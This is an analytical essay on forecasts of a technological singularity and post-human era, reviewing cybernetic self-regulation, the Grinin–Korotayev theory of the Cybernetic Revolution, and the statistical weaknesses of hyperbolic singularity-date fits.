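# Forecasts of a Technological Singularity and a Post-Human Era from Self-Regulating Systems: The Arguments and Their Track Record

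## What do forecasts of a singularity and a post-human era claim?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for present-day expectations to hold. A post-human era is a period in which the leading agents are altered humans, combinations of humans and machines, or machines alone. Forecasters from several schools of thought expect one or both within roughly a century. Their reasons differ a good deal, but most start from the observation that technology increasingly operates, corrects and improves itself, and that people do less and less of this work.

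That observation combines a claim about control (machines will need no operator) with a claim about speed (change will keep accelerating). Someone could accept the claim about control and still expect a fairly calm future. Feedback helps explain why.

### Feedback and self-regulation

A process has feedback when its own results return to it as an input. A household thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, turns the heating on when the room cools to 19 and off when it reaches 21. This is called negative feedback only because each response opposes the change in temperature that triggered it. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Peter Asaro describes the general loop as a mechanism that acts, receives information about the result, works out how far the result is from a goal, and acts again to reduce that distance. The engineering association IEEE gives two further examples, the pupil of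 the eye adjusting to light and a central bank adjusting interest rates.

In positive feedback, a change sets off more change in the same direction. If someone holds a microphone too near its loudspeaker, the microphone picks up the amplified sound, the amplifier boosts it again, and the speaker howls. If each trip around the loop makes the sound 10 per cent stronger, it is 2.6 times as strong after ten trips and about 117 times as strong after fifty. If the person moves the microphone back until each trip returns only 90 per cent of the sound, the noise dies away. Even a growing howl soon stops getting louder, because the amplifier reaches its maximum power.

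Engineers had used negative feedback since the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the founders of cybernetics generalised the idea to machines, animals and human intentions. The mathematician Norbert Wiener came to it through wartime work on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Asaro writes that the device never worked very well, but that its designers became convinced that feedback loops were fundamental to any goal-directed mechanism. Wiener (1948) named the field in *Cybernetics*, from the Greek for steersman, and the English psychiatrist Ashby (1956) defined it as the art of steersmanship.

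Two Russian researchers, Leonid and Anton Grinin, have built the most explicit forecast of an age of self-regulation on this foundation. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems* (2016), they call the technological revolution that began in the 1950s the "Cybernetic Revolution" because they see its main achievement as the regulation of complex processes, natural and artificial. A self-regulating system, in this sense, uses feedback from its surroundings to keep operating with little or no human intervention.

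That definition doesn't imply acceleration, because regulation stabilises a system and a singularity requires amplification. A world full of self-regulating factories, vehicles and medical implants might be very stable. To get from self-regulation to runaway change, a forecaster has to add another feedback loop, in which today's systems help make tomorrow's systems better or sooner. The cyberneticist Heylighen adds one explicitly in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. He defines cybernetics as the study of how goal-directed systems counteract disturbances, then argues that technical efficiency reinforces itself because it frees time and energy for research and makes new ideas easier to develop, test and communicate. That seems plausible for the past few centuries, but it is an empirical claim about economies and laboratories, and the theory of self-regulation doesn't support it.

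### Three kinds of growth

With positive feedback, three quantities that all start at 1 and at first grow by between 1 and 1.4 per cent a year can follow very different curves, depending on how strongly growth feeds on itself.

The exponential quantity doubles every 50 years. Its percentage growth rate never changes.

The hyperbolic quantity follows the formula 100/(100 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. Its percentage growth rate rises with its size (in calculus notation, dx/dt = x²/100). The rate is 1 per cent a year when the quantity is 1, 10 per cent when it is 10, and 100 per cent when it is 100. The quantity doubles by year 50, again by year 75, and again by year 87.5, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into the first hundred years.

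The logistic quantity follows an S-curve. It grows much like the exponential quantity at first, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero as it nears its ceiling, set here at 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 87.5 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | infinite | 3.1 |
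| 200 | 16 | (none) | 6.4 |
| 400 | 256 | (none) | 9.7 |

For the first fifty years the three columns barely differ. Errors of 10 or 20 per cent are common in historical data, so an analyst could fit any of these curves well to that period. The very large differences appear only later.

Specialists disagree about which curve fits the history of technology. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, list researchers who favour an exponential curve, a faster-than-exponential curve, a logistic curve, or a succession of S-curves in which a new technology takes over as an old one levels off. They also note that technologies improve at different rates and along different curves, so there may be no single right curve.

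An exponential curve never reaches infinity, and no year on it is special. Dating a singularity from an exponential trend therefore requires a separate threshold, such as the year when a computer of a certain price matches some estimate of the human brain's power.

### What "singularity" means

A mathematical singularity, in the sense used here, is a point at which an equation gives an infinite value. The formula in the table, 100/(100 − t), reaches one in year 100, and a year later it gives minus 100. Grinin and colleagues fit an equation of this shape to the frequency of major technological transitions over the past 40,000 years and arrive at a date in the early twenty-second century. They expect technological progress to slow in the late twenty-first and early twenty-second centuries, and they treat the singularity as a possible sign that an accelerating process is exhausting itself, not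 as a year of infinitely many inventions. I think this is the sensible reading of any such curve, since no real quantity becomes infinite and the formula must therefore stop holding by that date at the latest.

"Singularity" can also mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Histories of the term usually start with *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, a pioneer of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He gave no date or mechanism, and he did not make clear which of the two men chose the word. Later writers have treated the remark as a forecast by von Neumann. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading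 to the Second World War were mostly right, but that the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

Amnon Eden, who studied the controversy for a London think tank, likens the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which an outside observer can see nothing (*The Singularity Controversy*, 2016). He thinks the term comes from this comparison rather than from mathematics. That origin fits later usage better than it fits Ulam's sentence, because Ulam and his friend were both mathematicians and "essential singularity" is a standard term in complex analysis for a point near which a function behaves wildly.

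The remaining sense is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine capability that machines themselves drive. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many later writers date it to 1965), he reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He welcomed the prospect and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

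Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the idea of an intelligence explosion with that of a horizon beyond which the future cannot be predicted. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded" and gave greater-than-human intelligence as the cause. He reported that science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future", and that the harder they tried to extrapolate, the sooner they reached something they could not imagine. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he thought that von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. If he was wrong, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing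 it, and people would enjoy very powerful machines that never "woke up".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much wider public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which put the event at 2045. Leonid and Anton Grinin call the book's optimism boundless and its scientific grounding insufficient. They also object that singularity is "a mathematical notion" with no proper place in accounts of society or evolution. They nonetheless later calculated their own singularity date with Andrey Korotayev.

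Eden thinks one idea lies behind these accounts, and proposes that every careful version combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson does not fit this pattern easily, because he accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to treat the next step as more important than earlier leaps in complexity. The ingredients can also occur separately. A population might follow a hyperbola for centuries without any intelligent machines. Machines might design better machines for a decade and then reach a ceiling, which would be an intelligence explosion without growth ever becoming infinite. Ordinary exponential growth could also have social effects too strange for anyone to forecast. Evidence for one kind of singularity is therefore not automatically evidence for another, and a date calculated for one does not necessarily apply to the others.

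### What "post-human" means

Vinge's essay, subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, allows for several kinds of survivor. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that user and computer act as one, and biological improvement of the human brain. In all but the first, people are part of the resulting intelligence.

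In its mildest sense, "post-human" means a human being with an altered body. Grinin and Grinin largely use this sense when they place the present "at the threshold of the Post-human revolution". They expect much longer lives, non-biological replacements for organs and cells, electronic components inside the body, and systematic intervention in the genome. They see these changes as continuing a long medical tradition that runs from false teeth to artificial hearts and kidneys. Their forecast is less dramatic than that of the transhumanists, some of whom hope to leave the biological body behind. Grinin and Grinin also warn against treating the brain like an electronic device that can be moved from one casing to another.

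A stronger meaning is that people merge with machines, and the combination thinks in ways that neither could alone. Vinge called this route intelligence amplification. He suspected that it would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. In the best outcome he could imagine, humans "would become their own successors".

In the strongest sense of a post-human era, machines replace humans as the leading agents, whether or not any people remain. Vinge argued that such machines would not be humanity's tools, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He considered the physical extinction of humanity possible. But he admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for the period just after the singularity. This seems right, because anyone who takes seriously the idea that the singularity limits prediction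 has little basis for a detailed picture of what follows it.

Eden observes that writers tend to treat superintelligent machines as a threat to human existence and merged or enhanced humans as a triumph over disease and ageing. He blames much of the confusion in public debate on the use of one word for both. How easily a forecast can come true also depends on the meaning chosen. If artificial organs are enough, the post-human era began in a small way some decades ago, but a forecaster needs much more evidence to show that machines have displaced people as the main decision-makers.

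### The four lines of argument

The Grinins divide the history of technology into four long periods, each with a similar internal rhythm, and infer from the earlier rhythms that the present revolution will end in the 2060s or 2070s. Self-regulating systems would therefore spread, and much of the change in the human body would occur, decades before the singularity date that the Grinins calculated with Korotayev.

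That date comes from another line of argument, in which researchers fit a hyperbolic curve to long-run data (population, economic output, or a list of historical turning points) and find the year in which the curve becomes infinite. Heylighen reports that a hyperbolic model of innovation points to about 2040, more than half a century earlier than the result of Grinin and colleagues. Hyperbolic curves can evidently support quite different dates, depending on the inputs.

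Kurzweil relies on exponential trends, above all in the price and power of computing. His case depends on the trends continuing and on a reason to think that a given amount of computing brings a given amount of intelligence.

The forecasts by Good and Vinge depend least on a fitted historical curve. Vinge used the steady improvement of hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, but the predicted runaway comes from machines designing their own successors. As with the howling loudspeaker, whether this process runs away depends on whether each trip around the loop returns more than went in, and on how long that can continue.

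## How does the theory of the Cybernetic Revolution reach a post-human era?

Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev think technology spreads between societies more readily than most other causes of change, though they do not think it alone drives history. Neighbours can copy a society's ploughs, but not the good soil, favourable trade route or successful war that may have made it rich. Grinin and colleagues therefore divide history by how people made their living, and they look for the next great change in production too.

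### Four stages and three revolutions

In this theory, each long stage of technology is called a production principle. People lived first by hunting and gathering, then by farming and crafts, then by trade and industry, and since the 1950s they have been moving into a fourth stage, called "scientific-cybernetic". A production revolution opens every stage except the first. The Agrarian Revolution, which began about 12,000 years ago, replaced foraging with systematic food production and put animals to work. The Industrial Revolution, which the theory dates from the late fifteenth century to the early nineteenth, replaced hand labour with machines, and muscle with water and steam. The Cybernetic Revolution began with automation, electronics and synthetic materials, and should end once machines have largely taken over supervision as well.

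The trio's 2024 book, *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging*, divides each revolution into the same three phases. A new kind of production appears in a few places, it spreads while people improve it, and a second burst of invention brings it to maturity. Harper's chapter-by-chapter account of the book in *The Cybernetic Revolution* (2026) shows how it applies these phases to industry. Better navigation and early machinery came first, a complex industrial sector grew up in the seventeenth century, and steam power and mechanised factories completed the revolution after 1730.

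The revolution takes up only the first half of a production principle. In the second half, the new production spreads to most regions and then becomes dominant worldwide. Finally, inventors create things that do not fit the existing system and so prepare the next one. The table's dates for industry come from Harper. Its cybernetic dates come partly from Harper and partly from *Self-Regulation as a Global Evolutionary Mega-Trend*, an essay that sets out the same theory on a cosmic scale.

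| Phase | What happens | Industrial | Cybernetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New production appears in a few places | 1430–1600 | 1950s to mid-1990s |
| 2 | It spreads and improves | 1600–1730 | mid-1990s to 2030s |
| 3 | A second burst of invention completes the revolution | 1730–1830 | 2030s or 2040s to 2060s or 2070s |
| 4 | It expands into most regions and industries | 1830–1890 | directly afterwards |
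| 5 | It dominates the world | 1890–1929 | 2070s and 2080s |
| 6 | Inventions that don't fit prepare the next stage | 1929–1955 | after the 2080s |

On this timetable, personal computers and the internet belong to a phase in which existing technology spreads and improves, because most of the underlying devices date from the middle of the last century or earlier. The theory predicts a lull at this point. Some economists believe technical progress has slowed since the 1970s, and Grinin and colleagues treat any such slowdown as one of the regular dips and expect a powerful new acceleration after the 2030s.

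The phases also get shorter. The first industrial phase lasted 170 years and the last 26. According to the theory, the phases keep roughly the same proportions to one another in all three earlier production principles, and the theory uses these proportions to date the phases still to come.

### What counts as a self-regulating system

*Self-Regulation as a Global Evolutionary Mega-Trend* defines self-regulation broadly, as the ability of a system to stay stable and hold its basic parameters while its environment changes. This includes natural systems such as stars. Gravity pulls a star's gas inwards while the pressure of the hot gas pushes outwards, and the two balance for most of the star's life. When the hydrogen at the centre runs out, the core contracts and heats up until heavier elements start to burn, and the star settles into a new balance as a red giant.

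The essay traces this ability from stars into chemistry and life. In one experiment it cites, researchers let the RNA of a virus copy itself in a test tube and repeatedly moved some of it into fresh solution. Shorter strands copied themselves faster, so after 74 generations a molecule of 4,500 units had shrunk to 218. DNA later allowed organisms to store solutions that had worked, so they didn't have to search at random each time conditions changed. Nervous systems centralized control. Societies added layers of command, from three in a simple chiefdom to more than seven or eight in a modern state. The essay treats technology as the latest branch of this trend, which is more than ten billion years old.

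Machines form a similar hierarchy. A traffic light only follows its program. An air conditioner measures the temperature and corrects it. A more advanced system rearranges its internal connections until it reaches a stable state. The most advanced systems learn, make decisions and change how they deal with their surroundings, with minimal or no human intervention. The essay calls these "self-controllable", and the 2024 book calls them "self-managing". Harper explains that a self-regulating system looks after a complex process with a particular function, whereas a self-managing one can also look after itself.

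The essay's examples of self-controllable technology include ventilators and artificial hearts that choose their own mode of operation and detect emergencies, programs that trade shares thousands of times a day, and self-driving cars. It also cites pillows that remember the shape of a head and spectacles that darken in the sun as simple signs of where technology is heading. In biotechnology, it forecasts sensors inside living tissue and, with the help of nanotechnology, farming systems that regulate themselves. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Historical Process*, Grinin and Grinin (2015) list the ability to select the best mode of operation among several features of the whole revolution, along with savings in energy and materials, miniaturisation, and products adapted to the individual.

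The essay counts artificial intelligence as only one kind of self-controllable system. It argues that most technologies of the Cybernetic Revolution, such as genetic engineering, have nothing to do with artificial intelligence, and that even most "intelligent" devices will not develop into it, just as most animals have not evolved towards a human brain. Grinin and Grinin (2023), in *Technologies*, described artificial intelligence as by then one of the two key technologies, but still expected the decisive breakthrough to come in medicine.

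### Why ageing puts medicine first

The final phase of a revolution needs an industry to start in. Industrialisation took off in cotton, a fairly narrow trade. According to Harper, the theory requires cotton's modern counterpart to supply a basic necessity, fit the main trends of its time, earn high profits, have plenty of room to grow and combine easily with other fields. Medicine is the theory's best candidate, although it does not specify which branch of medicine will play cotton's role.

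In *Crossing the Threshold of Cyborgization*, Grinin and Grinin (2020) argue that ageing populations will give states, investors and scientists a strong reason to put money into health. They expect people aged 65 and over to outnumber children under five by more than two to one by 2050. Each worker would have more pensioners to support, and skilled labour would run short, first in the rich countries and later in China, India and elsewhere. Governments would have to raise the retirement age by ten or fifteen years and would want more disabled people in work, so people in their seventies and people with serious impairments would need to be fit for a job. A growing middle class in poorer countries would also start to spend more on doctors, and the danger of pandemics would make investment in health more urgent.

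Medical services account for about a tenth of world output. The essay on self-regulation cites World Bank figures showing that health spending per person rose from 454 dollars in 1995 to 950 dollars in 2010, or about 5 per cent a year.

Medicine then drives progress in other fields. An implant that monitors the blood needs nanotechnology to make it small enough and computing to interpret its readings. Surgeons need robots, and replacement tissue may come from a 3D printer. The theory groups these fields under the acronym MANBRIC, for medical, additive (3D printing), nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies. It predicts that the seven will converge from the 2030s into a single system of self-regulating production. Harper reports that the supporting evidence is roughly parallel growth in patents across the seven fields. This is suggestive at best, because fields can grow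 side by side without merging. A rising share of patents that combine several of the fields would support the claim better.

### From controlled processes to controlled bodies

The theory extends easily to the human body because it already treats medicine as the leading industry. The biochips that Grinin and Grinin describe would first record changes in the body and then respond to them, for instance by releasing a drug where it is needed. Brain-computer interfaces would let a patient move an artificial limb directly. Artificial organs are themselves complex self-regulating systems, and robots may eventually perform many operations without a surgeon. In each case, the machine takes over a decision that a doctor or patient used to make. The essay on self-regulation forecasts the first steps in the 2030s and 2040s and general use two or three decades later.

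Grinin and Grinin expect this post-human revolution to stay modest, for practical reasons. They doubt that a brain could work without a body, since running the body is the brain's main job, and they see no sense in replacing organs that work well. They think doctors will more often repair people with tissue grown from stem cells than with metal and plastic, and that artificial parts will probably always remain "supplementary". Whether a person repaired in these ways would count as post-human is a separate question.

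In the theory, behaviour comes under the same sort of control. Komlosy (2025), in *What Could Happen in the Next One Hundred Years?*, quotes its description of a "continuous medical-biotechnological environment". Systems in this environment would scan people constantly and refer them to a specialist if they detected worrying changes of mood. They might give an injection or artificial respiration without waiting for a doctor. The essay on self-regulation also predicts that automatic systems will recommend daily routines and help prevent illegal acts. Harper's review describes the predicted result in government, an "e-state" that would need fewer administrators, cost less and control its citizens much more closely. According to the theory, the Covid-19 pandemic brought this state nearer.

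### Why the acceleration ends

Ageing eventually slows the progress it has stimulated. The authors think older people are on average more conservative and slower to take up new things. They also change jobs less often, work fewer hours and buy less, and Harper names Japan as the country where these effects are clearest today. Older people's demand for medical treatment outweighs these effects at first, but no longer does by the end of the century, when the authors expect world population to level off at between nine and ten billion.

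Grinin and colleagues' account of the past gives a second reason to expect a slowdown. For most of history, they argue, better production fed more people, who produced more innovations. This positive feedback helps explain why a hyperbola fits the long record so well. Once the population stops growing, it can no longer drive that feedback.

That is why the singularity they calculate, at about 2106, marks the end of an acceleration. Harper compares it with world population, which also once followed a curve heading towards infinity, but whose growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

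### Testing the argument

Reduced to its essentials, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every production principle passes through the same six phases in roughly the same proportions, and the present one will do so too.
2. The present revolution is a revolution in regulation, so its final phase, from the 2030s, will spread systems that run themselves.
3. Ageing will provide enough demand and money for medicine to lead that phase and to pull the other MANBRIC technologies together.
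4. Self-regulating systems will extend their control from processes to the human body, and people will let them.
5. People who live longer, with bodies that such systems repair and regulate, have entered a post-human era.

The forecast that self-regulating systems will spread is hard to test because self-regulation is defined so broadly. If it means staying stable in a changing environment, then almost anything that lasts is self-regulating, and no future could prove the forecast wrong. The pillow counts, for example, even though its foam gives way under a head without measuring or correcting anything, and so contains no feedback loop.

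The narrower definition, a system that controls its own operation with little or no human help, is better but still loose, because it includes the nineteenth-century governor that kept a steam engine at a steady speed. Adding the ability to learn and decide excludes the governor. But the essay gives self-driving cars as an existing case, so the forecast for the 2030s must be about how widespread and how independent such systems become, and the essay gives no figures for either. It could have included predictions of, for example, what share of operations a robot would carry out alone in 2050, or how many hours an average delivery vehicle would run between human interventions. Without such figures, an admirer and a sceptic could both take the same hospital in 2050 as evidence that they were right.

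The essay also gives two date ranges for the start of the most mature phase, between the 2020s and the 2030s in the abstract and between the 2030s and the 2040s in the body. Together they span a wide range for a phase that should last about thirty years.

The claim that medicine will lead could be refuted much more easily, which is a strength. If self-managing systems spread rapidly in the 2030s but came from software companies and reached hospitals late, Premise 2 would look right but the theory's main causal story would be wrong. The Grinins partly allow for this in *Technologies*, where a medical breakthrough is the main scenario among several.

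The essay describes the abilities to evolve and to maintain stability as generally opposite trends, which combine only in some cases. The theory therefore needs a separate source of acceleration, and for the coming decades that source is ageing. Better medicine lengthens lives, longer lives increase the demand for medicine, and that demand funds more research. Harper rightly describes this as positive feedback.

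It cannot run very far, though. If health spending grew two percentage points a year faster than the economy, its share of world output would double from a tenth to a fifth in about 35 years. Two more doublings would take it to four-fifths. Demand does not guarantee discoveries either. Rich countries have badly wanted a cure for dementia for decades and still don't have one. An ageing society might also spend its extra money on pensions and nursing, which would leave less for research. The 2024 book allows for such futures. Harper's list of its scenarios for individual states includes one in which the elderly lock in public spending and another in which society settles into an equilibrium with little prospect of change.

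The theory thus expects ageing to contribute both to an acceleration in the 2030s and to a slowdown only towards 2100. The demographic argument explains why each effect might occur, but gives no strong reason to expect either at those times. The dates depend mostly on the sequence of production principles.

That sequence is a small sample of three completed cases, and Grinin and colleagues decide where each one begins and ends. Harper notes that many scholars date the Industrial Revolution from 1750 to 1950. Grinin and colleagues start it in 1430, which makes the industrial production principle 525 years long, and a later start would change the proportions of all its phases. They start the hunter-gatherer principle 40,000 years ago in their article but about 50,000 years ago in the 2024 book. They choose this period because recognisably modern behaviour, such as art, seems to flourish then,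 although *Homo sapiens* fossils date back at least 200,000 years. These choices are defensible, but a historian who didn't know the theory could easily make others.

Even if the proportions were beyond dispute, Grinin and colleagues would still have to explain why those proportions should hold again. They criticise forecasts based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because it has no sufficient theoretical explanation. Their own proportions have much the same problem. It makes good sense that inventions have to spread before they mature, and that a mature system accumulates oddities from which a new one can grow. This supports the order of the phases but does not explain why the second phase of the present revolution should last about forty years rather than eighty. The past sequence can justify a modest expectation that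 the technologies of the 1950s will be followed by others. Grinin and colleagues do deserve some credit for publishing their dates in advance, since events can then count against them.

It remains uncertain whether people will let such systems into their bodies and their government. Published reviews of the 2024 book criticise it most strongly on this point, and Komlosy's is the most critical. She is not convinced that the Cybernetic Revolution must proceed as predicted, and she sees some "technological solutionism" in the book, the belief that every human problem has a technical fix. She wants more attention to the limits of supposedly self-improving systems, to unintended consequences and to public resistance. Her main example is the pandemic, which normalised remote services and health tracking, as described in the book, but also set off a mass movement against digital surveillance. Her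 claim that governments constructed the health crisis out of a mild disease is very hard to reconcile with millions of deaths. But the backlash was real, and it could well slow the adoption of health-monitoring systems.

The authors have apparently not replied to Komlosy in print, but their books contain part of an answer. In their 2016 book, Grinin and Grinin count themselves among the "careful optimists" and say that society should find suitable restrictions before it introduces a technology, because it usually finds them only after the damage is done. Komlosy reports that the trio dismiss transhumanist fantasies as myths and are open to moratoria on some research. According to Harper's summary, they also warn of frustration, alienation and serious conflict over the e-state. They therefore foresee resistance but don't let it alter the forecast, and on this point Komlosy's objection stands.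 If resistance could delay or stop the final phase, the dates ought to depend on politics, but in their model the dates depend only on earlier phases.

The sociologist Goldstone (2025), in *Review of ‘Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging’*, is friendlier but raises a deeper difficulty, because he treats the post-human outcome as something that societies will choose or refuse. He notes that the heroes of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* travel between stars but still have ordinary human bodies, as though their societies had decided to leave human nature alone. He also asks what would happen to democracy if the rich lived for centuries and the poor for decades, and whether people will accept a more regulated life or insist on some novelty and freedom.

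All three reviewers have some connection to the theory's proponents. Goldstone has published with Grinin and Korotayev, and the reviews by Harper and Komlosy appeared in *Social Evolution & History*, the journal that carried the Grinins' own 2015 article. That makes it more striking that two of the three doubt whether people will accept the predicted changes. A theory of production can suggest what engineers will be able to build and who might pay for it. Predicting that whole populations will accept permanent monitoring and altered bodies also requires a theory of consent, which the production principles do not include.

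## How is a singularity date calculated from the history of technology?

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev calculate their singularity date by turning the phases of their theory into a speed and finding when that speed would become infinite. The method comes from Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist who presented it at an astronomy seminar in Moscow in November 2003. He applied it to the whole history of life on Earth. The method needs only a list of dated turning points (a milestone series), so other researchers have tried it on quite different lists.

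### From dates to a curve

Panov takes the number of years between one turning point and the next, and divides one by it. A gap of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01 turning points a year, and a gap of 20 years becomes 0.05. In all the calculations below, the rate belongs to the year in which the gap begins. The analyst then looks for a curve of the form

rate = C / (t* − t)

where t is the year, C is a constant and t* is the singularity date, when the rate becomes infinite. To find t*, the analyst tries many dates, fits the best curve for each, and keeps the date that leaves the smallest total squared error. Most versions also allow an exponent on the bottom of the fraction. If the exponent comes out close to 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola.

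Grinin and colleagues use the start of each phase in their theory as a turning point. The last phase of their Industrial Revolution ran from 1730 to 1830, which gives a rate of 0.01 turning points a year. The phase from 1929 to 1955 lasted 26 years, so its rate is 0.038. The first phase of the Cybernetic Revolution then took 40 years, and the rate fell to 0.025. The rate also fell when farming began, as a phase of 2,700 years followed one of 1,500. In their theory, such dips are a normal part of each cycle.

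The table compares some of the recorded rates with the two curves that Grinin and colleagues fitted, which end in 2018 and 2106.

| Phase begins | Length in years | Recorded rate | Curve ending 2018 | Curve ending 2106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 BCE | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 800 CE | 630 | 0.0016 | 0.0026 | 0.0029 |
| 1430 | 170 | 0.0059 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 |
| 1730 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
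| 1830 | 60 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 1929 | 26 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| 1955 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.024 |

These rates are based on the number of phases, not the number or importance of inventions. The theory stipulates six phases for every production principle. If Grinin and colleagues had divided the industrial era into three phases instead, its rates would be roughly half as high.

### Four fits and their dates

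Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, applies the same procedure to two longer lists. The first, compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis, has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Kurzweil used it for a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. The second is Panov's list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991.

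In the next table, x is the number of years before the singularity date. R² is the share of the variation in the rates that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| List | Gaps | Fitted rate | Date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinin and colleagues, observed phases | 19 | 1.55 / x^0.9 | 2018 | 0.98 |
| The same list with forecast phases | 23 | 3.32 / x^0.98 | 2106 | 0.98 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | 26 | 2.054 / x^1.003 | 2029 | 0.999 |
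| Panov | 19 | 1.886 / x^1.01 | 2027 | 0.999 |

Korotayev rounds the last two exponents to 1, so the number of turning points per year is about 2 divided by the number of years left until the singularity. Two billion years before the singularity, there was about one turning point every billion years. Two thousand years before it, there was one per millennium, and in the early nineteenth century there was one per century. Whenever the rate doubles, the speed at which it rises quadruples.

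Rounding the exponent causes larger errors in the curve for the observed phases. Grinin and colleagues round it from 0.9 to 1 but keep the constant at 1.55. For 1730, the simplified formula gives a rate of 0.0054, about half the recorded figure.

Kurzweil described the acceleration in his chart as exponential. Korotayev shows that this is a mistake, since an exponential curve fits the Modis–Kurzweil list poorly, with an R² of only 0.28. He adds that Kurzweil printed a textbook picture of a hyperbola a few pages after the chart without noticing that it had the same shape. Kurzweil's date of 2045 therefore did not come from the hyperbolic curve, so objections to that curve do not directly affect the date.

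### What happens at the date

Korotayev interprets 2027 and 2029 as the end of an acceleration, just as he and the Grinins interpret 2106. He expects an inflection point, after which the pace of change falls over the long term, and he thinks this fall began some decades ago. His main analogy, like Harper's, is world population, which stopped following a similar hyperbolic curve in about 1970.

Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, says that independent Australian, Russian and American calculations all point to a crucial branching of possible futures around the middle of this century. Korotayev disputes that there were three such calculations. He says that neither Kurzweil nor the Australian economist Graeme Snooks ever calculated a mathematical singularity, and that Panov was almost the only person to do so before Korotayev himself.

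Korotayev's position has become less clear. *The World Stands on the Threshold of the Era of Technological Singularity* (Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev, 2025) gives a probability "close to one" for human-level artificial intelligence by 2027–2029 and for a fundamental change in how humanity evolves. The general pace of change could in principle slow at the same time, but the two forecasts would lead most readers to prepare for very different decades.

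Kurzweil gives the date no mathematical meaning. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he says his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are large but finite.

The curves are already hard to take literally. By late 2026 the Modis–Kurzweil formula implies about one turning point a year and Panov's implies several, each supposedly comparable to the invention of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. The 2018 date has also passed, and Grinin and colleagues remarked soon afterwards that the rate would have become infinite "already last year" if the old pattern had continued.

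The singularity date can still be read as an inflection point, but partly because that reading predicts so little. Real growth can't become infinite, so it has to depart from any hyperbola by the curve's singularity date. Evidence that change is slowing therefore has to come from something other than the fitted curve.

### How firmly the data fix the date

An R² of 0.98 or 0.999 is weaker support for a particular year than it seems, because the regressions fit the logarithms of the rates. They use logarithms because the rates in the Modis–Kurzweil list differ by a factor of more than 100 million. On that scale, a curve can have a high R² if it gets the order of magnitude right. If we compare the 2018 curve with the rates themselves, its R² drops from 0.98 to about 0.86. It falls more than a quarter short of the rate for 1929 and overshoots the one for 1955 by nearly half.

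The fit also changes very little when the singularity date moves. For the 19 gaps that Grinin and colleagues regard as observed, refitting the curve with the date at 2106 instead of 2018 lowers R² from 0.98 to 0.97, and a date of 2200 lowers it to 0.96. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, moving the date from 2029 to 2100 lowers R² by only about 0.001.

A milestone from 200 million years ago is, for practical purposes, as far from 2029 as it is from 2200. Events in deep time therefore help to fix the constant C but contain almost no information about t*, which comes from the last few gaps between milestones. A very high R² is evidence that the list as a whole roughly follows a hyperbola, but it provides almost no evidence about which century the hyperbola ends in.

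### Putting a forecast into the fit

Adding only four gaps to the calculation moves the singularity date from 2018 to 2106. The gaps begin in 1995, 2030, 2055 and 2070, and last 35, 25, 15 and 10 years. All four lengths are forecasts, including the first, because the phase that began in 1995 has not finished.

Grinin and colleagues derive the lengths of the present production principle's phases from the proportions of earlier principles. In the three completed principles, the first phase took 33, 29 and 32 per cent of the total. The present principle's first phase lasted 40 years, so the total would be between 120 and 140 years. They settle on 135 and divide the remaining years among the later phases in the usual proportions.

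The regression then uses these numbers as data. Each forecast phase is shorter than the one before, by ratios taken from a history that already fits a hyperbola, so the new points are bound to lie near some hyperbola. The unchanged R² of 0.98 is therefore no evidence for the forecast. The calculation shows that the date would be about 2106 if the theory is right. With longer forecast phases, the same regression would have given a later year.

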